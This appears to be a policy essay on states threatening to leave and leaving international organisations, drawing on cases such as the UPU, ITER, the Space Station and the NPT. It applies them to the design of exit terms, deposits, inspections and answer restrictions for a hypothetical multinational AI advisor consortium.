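States threaten to leave international organisations much more often than they leave. In *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (2026), von Borzyskowski and Vabulas count 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, three or four a year across 534 organisations. They report that, "by some calculations", states did not carry out about 90% of their threats. Vabulas put the figure at 80% in an interview with Khan, *Dr. Felicity Vabulas on her book “Exit from International Organizations”* (2025).

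The proportion of threats that states carry out may differ in regional organisations. Panke, Grundsfeld and Tverskoi (2025) found more than 120 threats to leave and more than 50 departures since 1945. States would have carried out around 40% of those threats if every departure had followed one. If they carried out only 10%, most departures came without a recorded threat. Either way, M's partners could not safely assume that it was bluffing.

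A threat to leave that a state does not carry out may have succeeded, failed or never been serious. The postal dispute of 2018–19 is a fairly clear success. The United States wanted lower costs, particularly compared with China's, and threatened to leave the Universal Postal Union, which sets the rates that postal services charge one another for delivering foreign mail. According to Supply Chain Dive (2019), members meeting in Geneva in September 2019 rejected one proposal by 78 votes to 57, then approved a compromise. The compromise let countries that imported more than 75,000 tonnes of mail and parcels set their own rates from July 2020, and the United States stayed.

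The American threat worked partly because other countries also disliked the old rates. In *UPU member countries reach unanimous agreement on postal remuneration rates*, the Universal Postal Union quotes its head, Bishar Hussein, as saying the decision averted the possible exit of one member and "many other disappointed countries". M might have similar success if several members thought the advisor's fees were unfair, but it would have more difficulty if it wanted an advantage at everyone else's expense.

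Threats to leave the International Whaling Commission had mixed results. After the commission changed its whaling policies in 1959, Britain and Japan dropped their threats, but the Netherlands left anyway and returned in 1962. Japan later spent years trying to end the commission's ban on commercial whaling, but the other members kept it, and Japan announced its departure in 2018. After leaving, Japan could resume commercial whaling on its own, but M could not get new answers from the advisor.

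Good Authority's *Good to know exiting an international organization*, also by von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, reports that two-thirds of withdrawals were attempts to negotiate change and that exit alone rarely leads to deep reforms. Neither that article nor their 2026 brief gives a success rate for threats. Panke and colleagues found that regional organisations that changed in response to threats or departures often became stronger, which may not be what the dissatisfied member wanted.

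Leaving can also win reform, but slowly. The United States announced in 1983 that it would leave UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural agency, and returned in 2003 after UNESCO changed its budget and hiring. About half of withdrawing states eventually return to the same organisation. M would receive no answers in the meantime, and a 20-year wait might outlast its archive and its engineers' careers.

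Leaving can also reduce other countries' and investors' trust in a state. *The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2025) associates withdrawal with worse political risk ratings and lower investor confidence. Other states become less likely to sign treaties with the country that left or to elect it to the UN Security Council. If M planned to rent computers abroad or find new partners for an AI project, this loss of trust could worsen its outside option.

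The same study finds that states which left economic organisations suffered only limited material losses on average. That should not reassure M, because states are more likely to leave when they have less to lose or can replace what they lose. The average is therefore a poor guide to the losses of a state that depends on an advisor with no good substitute. A member whose hospitals used the advisor every day might threaten to leave, see its partners refuse its demands, and have to back down. Its partners would then take its next threat less seriously.

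Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas also find that states are more likely to withdraw when their power is declining, because they expect to have less bargaining power later. A chip supplier might therefore threaten to leave before its partners found other suppliers. M doesn't face this decline as long as new answers keep its archive up to date. But if it gave notice and the consortium cut off its live access early, it would lose bargaining power as its retained knowledge became outdated during the negotiations.

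### When the largest member threatens to leave

The largest member might threaten to leave and take the means of running the advisor with it. In Forethought's organisation, the United States could win ordinary votes without making threats, but it would need other founders' support for major decisions. It might therefore threaten to leave to get a major decision it could not win by voting.

In January 2026 President Trump announced that the United States would leave 66 international bodies. Good Authority classes only six of these as formal intergovernmental organisations, but the United States had never before left more than two such organisations in a year. It was not leaving the United Nations or the World Bank, where it has more power. This suggests that a large share of the votes could help keep the United States in a consortium, but would also make the other members more dependent on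 it.

*When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024) found that 44 of the 51 organisations that had lost an economically powerful member survived. The United States left 12 organisations between 1919 and 2011. None of them collapsed, and it later rejoined six.

The study even associates a powerful member's departure with a lower risk of collapse, but this is weak evidence that such departures help. The estimated risk falls to practically zero in the following year, which is what this kind of statistical model produces when no organisation in the data collapsed that soon after such a departure. By contrast, a founding member's departure multiplied the risk by about five, with a margin of error from roughly 1.4 to 20. The United States would be both a founder and the most powerful member, so these averages don't clearly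 predict what would happen if it left.

The organisation's purpose probably matters more. The UN Industrial Development Organization lost a quarter of its budget when the United States left in 1996, but it cut its staff, restructured and survived. The International Bauxite Association, a group of countries that produced aluminium ore, dissolved after Australia left. Australia had produced 30% of the world's bauxite, and the remaining members could not replace its influence on the market. If the United States withdrew only its money from an AI consortium, the other members might be able to replace it. If they lost American chips and AI companies, their position would be much more like that of the bauxite producers.

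Survival is also a low standard in this research, where an organisation counts as alive if it has at least three members and a secretariat and holds a full meeting at least once every ten years. The other founders would want the advisor to keep working, and the risk of losing it could force them to make concessions long before any member left.

Suppose that the United States and the other eight founders together create benefits worth 100. The United States could get 70 alone, but the others could get only 5 without it. Under the equal-split rule, the United States gets 82.5.

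| The other founders' position | The US alone | The others alone | US share | The others' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No substitute | 70 | 5 | 82.5 | 17.5 |
| A modest advisor of their own | 70 | 20 | 75 | 25 |
| No substitute, but able to disable the American computers | 40 | 5 | 67.5 | 32.5 |

On these invented numbers, the power to disable the American computers helps the others more than a modest advisor does. But they would have to convince the United States that they would use that power, even though an attack might provoke retaliation and would not give them an advisor. They could use a modest advisor of their own without an attack.

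Another possible protection is to discourage powerful members from leaving. The Loop's *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations* proposes special penalties for them in exit clauses, along with privileges such as veto rights to keep them involved. The United States would have to agree to such penalties when it signed the treaty, and could still refuse to pay them when it left.

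If the United States left, Forethought's design would give the eight other founders some of what they needed for a substitute. They would host half of the computers and hold eight of the nine shares of the weights, and six shares would be enough to unlock the model. If they had kept a complete encrypted copy outside the United States and the American government could not disable their chips, they could keep running the version of the advisor that existed when the United States left. Improving that version would be harder, because the companies that had developed it would probably be American.

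## Terms that bind a member after it has left

If Member M left after failing to get better terms, its partners would want some of its promises to keep binding it. These surviving obligations might include keeping the advisor's answers secret, not training models on them, or helping to pay for computers the consortium had already ordered.

Treaties often create duties that bind a member after it has left. For example, Helfer notes that many investment treaties protect existing foreign investments for 10, 15 or 20 years after the treaty ends. Enforcing such duties against a former member is harder than creating them, and depends on what the other members can do if it refuses to comply.

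### What would make a former member comply

M's partners could carry out some terms without its help, because they would control the advisor or already hold M's money. Other terms would depend on inspectors, a court, or M's concern for its reputation. A few terms would have no reliable means of enforcement.

| Term | What would enforce it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| M gets no new answers | The consortium runs the advisor | Fails if M hosts a working copy |
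| M loses a deposit if it breaks the terms | The consortium holds the money | Somebody must first detect and prove a breach |
| M builds no large data centre | Inspection | M can refuse to admit inspectors |
| M pays what it still owes | Arbitration and reputation | M can refuse to take part |
| M shares no answers with other states | Reputation | Leaks are hard to trace |
| M deletes its archive | Nothing reliable | Copies are easy to hide |

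M could care about its reputation, especially if its former partners supplied its chips. But, as Schmidt argues, withdrawal itself damages a state's relations with other treaty members, so M might have less to lose by breaking a promise afterward.

### Leaving the ITER fusion project

ITER is an experimental fusion reactor in southern France. Its members are China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia, the United States and Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community. The *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization*, published in the Official Journal of the European Union in 2006, sets out the terms for leaving.

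No member may give notice of withdrawal until the agreement has been in force for ten years, and Euratom, as the host, may never do so. A withdrawal takes effect at the end of the financial year after the year of notice, so the member stays for one to two more years. Before the agreement came into force, a signatory could leave the temporary arrangement on 120 days' notice.

A member that leaves still owes its full contribution to building the reactor. If it leaves once the reactor is operating, it also owes its share of the cost of dismantling it. The agreement gives the others no sure way to collect, because disputes go to consultation and mediation, and then to arbitration only if both sides agree. Members also make many components at home as part of their contributions, and if a former member stopped building a part, money might not replace it quickly.

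An AI consortium could copy ITER's rule that a host may not withdraw, but in Forethought's design several founders, including the United States, would be hosts and so could not leave. Europe and Japan competed to host ITER, so governments will sometimes accept such a restriction if they want the project badly enough. The rule would make a host's departure unlawful but would not stop the host from taking over the building.

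ITER members license the inventions they make for the project to one another, permanently and free of charge, for use in publicly funded fusion research. These licences survive a withdrawal, so the former member and the remaining members can keep using each other's inventions.

The agreement is less clear about military use. Members may use the project's technology only for peaceful purposes, and France stays bound by this rule after it takes over the old reactor to dismantle it. No clause explicitly extends the rule to a member that leaves. A general clause preserves "continuing" obligations, but a former member could argue that the peaceful-use rule applied only to members. M could make the same argument about a promise not to train models on the advisor's answers.

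ITER's staff serve for up to five years at a time, and the organisation owns what they invent. The agreement doesn't restrict where they work afterward. It protects confidential know-how only if that know-how is documented, so it doesn't cover the tacit knowledge that engineers take home.

These terms suit a project whose members all hope to build their own fusion reactors. A consortium that feared breakout would want much tighter limits on information, though it could still use ITER's financial rules.

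### The Space Station, Intelsat and URENCO

The 1998 agreement on the International Space Station lets a partner leave on one year's notice. A former partner must continue to protect technical data it received from the others. Canada, which supplied the station's robotic arm, has an extra duty because the agreement treats its contribution as essential. If Canada left, it would have to give the United States the hardware, drawings, software, spare parts and tools needed to keep using the Canadian equipment, and the two governments would negotiate compensation.

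M's partners could similarly ask its 40 engineers to write down their procedures and train their replacements before M's withdrawal took effect. The consortium could check this fairly easily, since the work would take place on its own site. It would still lose any knowledge the engineers could not put into words.

Under Intelsat's interim agreement of 1964, according to Forethought, members could own and operate their own ground stations, while the organisation owned the satellites. A member that left could have kept its ground station and whatever it had learned from Intelsat's technical data, but the station would have been of little use until another satellite system was available. M would be in much the same position, because it would have its archive and engineers but no advisor.

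The case of A. Q. Khan and URENCO, the uranium enrichment company, shows how secrecy can fail once a person has gone home. The Dutch authorities prosecuted Khan after he had left for Pakistan but never secured a lasting conviction. If one of M's engineers broke a promise of secrecy, the consortium would probably need M's police and courts to act, and M's government might itself be using the secrets.

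### What governments proposed after North Korea left the NPT

At the NPT's 2005 review conference, the European Union proposed that a state that leaves the treaty should remain responsible for any breaches it committed as a member. The EU also wanted nuclear material and equipment that the state had acquired for peaceful purposes to stay under safeguards. Governments also discussed giving suppliers the right to take back what they had provided.

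The UN Security Council took up these ideas in Resolution 1887, adopted in September 2009. It affirmed that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before leaving, and promised to address any notice of withdrawal without delay. On equipment, it only encouraged suppliers to make the right of return a condition of their exports, and urged them to require that safeguards continue on what they had supplied. A supplier that did so would rely on its own export agreement rather than on the NPT.

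The NPT's members have not adopted these terms as common rules for states that leave. Some non-aligned governments objected that new conditions would in effect amend Article X, and the United States itself had called withdrawal a "sovereign right" in 2005, as Bunn and Timerbaev recount. The 2026 review conference ended without agreement, so it added no rules.

Responsibility for earlier breaches is the most useful of these terms where a court or similar body can hear the complaint. Helfer cites the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, which kept its authority to hear complaints against Trinidad and Tobago about events that occurred before the country's withdrawal from a human rights treaty took effect. M's partners could likewise seek compensation after M left for restricted files it had copied as a member, but only if they discovered the copying and M had accepted the tribunal's authority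 in the original treaty.

A right to the return of equipment would have done little to stop North Korea, which had built its own plutonium facilities. Removing even the Soviet research reactor would have required North Korea's cooperation, and nobody could have taken back its scientists' training.

The right would be more useful against a host member, because the consortium could require the host to return jointly owned chips. But if M returned its answer archive, its partners would gain nothing unless they knew M had kept no copy.

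### Proving that an archive is gone

The remaining members could watch a former member's officials erase a disk, but even a search of every government building could miss a copy on a memory stick in a private house.

M's ministries would also have copied useful answers into manuals, contracts and plans. If the advisor had explained how to fix a vaccine plant, M could hardly delete the answer without rewriting the plant's operating instructions. Even a willing government would find it difficult to comply with a demand to delete everything.

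The consortium could ask for less by restricting only the answers about building advanced AI. If these made up 6,000 of M's 100,000 answers, M's officials could read those 6,000 only on terminals connected to the consortium's servers, and M could keep ordinary copies of the rest. When M left, its partners could disconnect the terminals without having to trust M to delete anything. Officials could still copy a few answers by hand, but copying thousands unnoticed would be harder.

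The operator could also word sensitive answers slightly differently for each member. If a copy appeared in another country, the wording might show which member had leaked it. This would not reveal how M's engineers used the answers at home.

### Refusing some questions from the start

The advisor can most reliably keep a sensitive answer out of M's archive by withholding it. This wouldn't require M's cooperation after it left, but it would make membership less useful to everyone.

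Suppose again that 6,000 of M's 100,000 questions are about building advanced AI, and that the advisor recognises and refuses 90% of them. It also mistakenly refuses 5% of the harmless questions.

| | Questions | Refused | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| About building advanced AI | 6,000 | 5,400 | 600 |
| About other matters | 94,000 | 4,700 | 89,300 |

On these invented figures, the consortium would refuse almost as many harmless questions as sensitive ones. The 600 sensitive answers that got through might still be enough for M, especially if it had worded its questions carefully or split one revealing question into several ordinary ones. The answer to a question about cooling a chip factory, for example, might be as useful for a hospital's computers as for an AI project.

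M might accept the restriction if it applied to every member, but it would have good reason to object if the United States could ask questions that M could not. The members could instead allow sensitive questions only for joint projects, with staff from several countries reading the answers together.

### Paying engineers to wait

The consortium could require its engineers to wait a year or two before joining another AI project. Some of their knowledge would become outdated during the wait as methods improved.

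M would have little reason to enforce such a rule against people working for its own government. The consortium could give the engineers a reason to comply by paying them during the wait and stopping the payments if they joined M's project. At $500,000 each per year, paying all 40 for two years would cost $40 million, which is little compared with the cost of an advanced AI system.

M could offer more to the people receiving these payments, and they might secretly do some work for it. The payments would probably work best with people who already preferred to stay abroad or move into other research. They would be least effective with the few experienced engineers M wanted most, because M could afford to pay them very well.

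### Deposits and inspections

Each member could also pay a deposit when it joined. If M later broke its promises, the consortium would keep some or all of the money. M would have a financial reason to comply if the deposit multiplied by the chance of detection exceeded what it expected to gain by cheating. If training a model on the archive was worth $500 million to M and its partners had a 20% chance of catching it, the deposit would have to exceed $2.5 billion.

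If the consortium kept the whole deposit as soon as M left, M could no longer lose it by cheating. M would have a better reason to comply if the consortium returned the money over several years. Suppose it held $3 billion and returned $600 million at the end of each year. With the same 20% chance of detection, the deposit would initially discourage cheating worth up to $600 million to M. After three years, with $1.2 billion left, that limit would fall to $240 million. This might be enough if M's archive had lost value at a similar pace.

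A deposit that M lost simply by leaving would also weaken its bargaining position. In the earlier equal-split example, M's outside option was 25, its partners' was 60, and M received 32.5 of a joint total of 100. Losing a deposit worth 5 would reduce M's outside option to 20 and raise its partners' to 65. M's share would then fall to 27.5, even if it never left. M would want an independent body to hold the money and judge any alleged breach.

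Inspections could show whether M was preparing a large project of its own. During the notice period, its partners could visit its data centres, count its chips and ask what any new chips were for. They could make live access to the advisor conditional on these visits, so that M would lose that access early if it refused.

That incentive would end on the day M left. North Korea ordered international inspectors out before it withdrew, so a government that has decided to leave may refuse inspectors even if it has a duty to admit them. The consortium could keep some influence by returning each instalment of the deposit only after another inspection.

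### Whether costly exit keeps members in or keeps them out

Each of these terms makes leaving less attractive, but some states might refuse to join a body they could not easily leave. Helfer compares an exit clause to insurance because it protects a state if the agreement turns out badly. The clause can therefore encourage more states to join and accept greater commitments. But if members can leave whenever the agreement becomes inconvenient, their partners have less reason to invest in it.

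*Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010), the main study of how negotiators handle withdrawal, examined a random sample of 142 international agreements and found that 60% had an exit clause. Nearly all the human rights agreements had one, but more than half of the security agreements did not. The study also looked at 86 agreements, probably the ones with exit clauses (86 is about 60% of 142), and found that notice periods tended to be longer where states had more reason to cheat.

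This suggests that negotiators adjust the difficulty of leaving to the risks they face. *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (Koremenos, 2016) found withdrawal clauses in 70% of a later sample and argued that notice periods help prevent states from exploiting the right to leave. Negotiators also seem to choose the length of the notice period deliberately. *Exit Clauses* (Huysmans and Crombez, 2016) found that it differed from the twelve-month default in general treaty law in more than half of that sample.

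However, most of the 142 agreements were between two states, so one departure would end the agreement, whereas a consortium of nine could continue without M. The findings also describe what negotiators wrote, which doesn't show whether an easier or harder exit would have brought in more members.

*How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences* (Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger, 2020) examines how withdrawal terms affect states' willingness to sign, using 619 environmental treaties. Between 2004 and 2014, compared with treaties that required exactly twelve months' notice of withdrawal, the odds that a state would sign were about ten times as high for treaties that required more notice and about a sixth as high for those that required less. States may therefore prefer a treaty that makes it harder for other members to leave suddenly, even though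 the same rule binds them too.

That result is much less certain than its size suggests. Only about 2% of the treaties, roughly a dozen, required more than twelve months' notice, and in the previous decade such treaties attracted fewer signatures rather than more. The odds that a state would sign a treaty were about a seventh as high if the treaty allowed sanctions against members that broke the rules. Deposits may also deter states, because a state that accepts a long notice period may still refuse to risk a fine.

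A state's odds of signing a treaty also roughly doubled if it had already signed four treaties with the same notice period rather than one. The consortium's drafters might therefore find it easier to get agreement on an ordinary twelve-month notice period than on an unusual one, even if the unusual one suited AI better.

The same exit terms affect states differently, which complicates the simple trade-off. Meyer (2010), in *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law*, examines the concessions that states make to reach agreement with one whose power is growing. If M expected its options outside the consortium to improve, it would value an easy exit more than a chip supplier would if it expected its importance to decline. The supplier might prefer strict terms that kept its partners in the consortium. Meyer also offers an explanation for why weak agreements often become stricter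 later. This suggests that the consortium could start with easy exit terms and tighten them once members had seen the advisor work.

Whether M joins can also depend on how much it would lose by leaving. Suppose M expects a 60% chance that membership will be worth 20 and a 40% chance that it will be worth −40, perhaps because one member takes control. M can leave if membership turns out to be worth −40.

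| Cost of leaving | M's expected gain from joining | Would M join? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | Yes |
| 15 | 6 | Yes |
| 30 | 0 | It would be indifferent |
| Leaving is impossible | −4 | No |

With an exit cost of 15, M would still join, but it could no longer credibly threaten to leave for an advantage worth less than 15. The consortium could set a higher cost for states that were keen to join, but a single treaty for all members would probably have to keep the cost low enough for the most doubtful state the consortium needed.

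Governments may also worry too much about easy exit. Helfer reports that states withdrew from only 191 of 5,416 multilateral agreements between 1945 and 2004, or 3.5%. Members leaving most of those agreements could take much less with them than an advisor's answers, so the figure is only a rough guide to how often members would leave an AI consortium.
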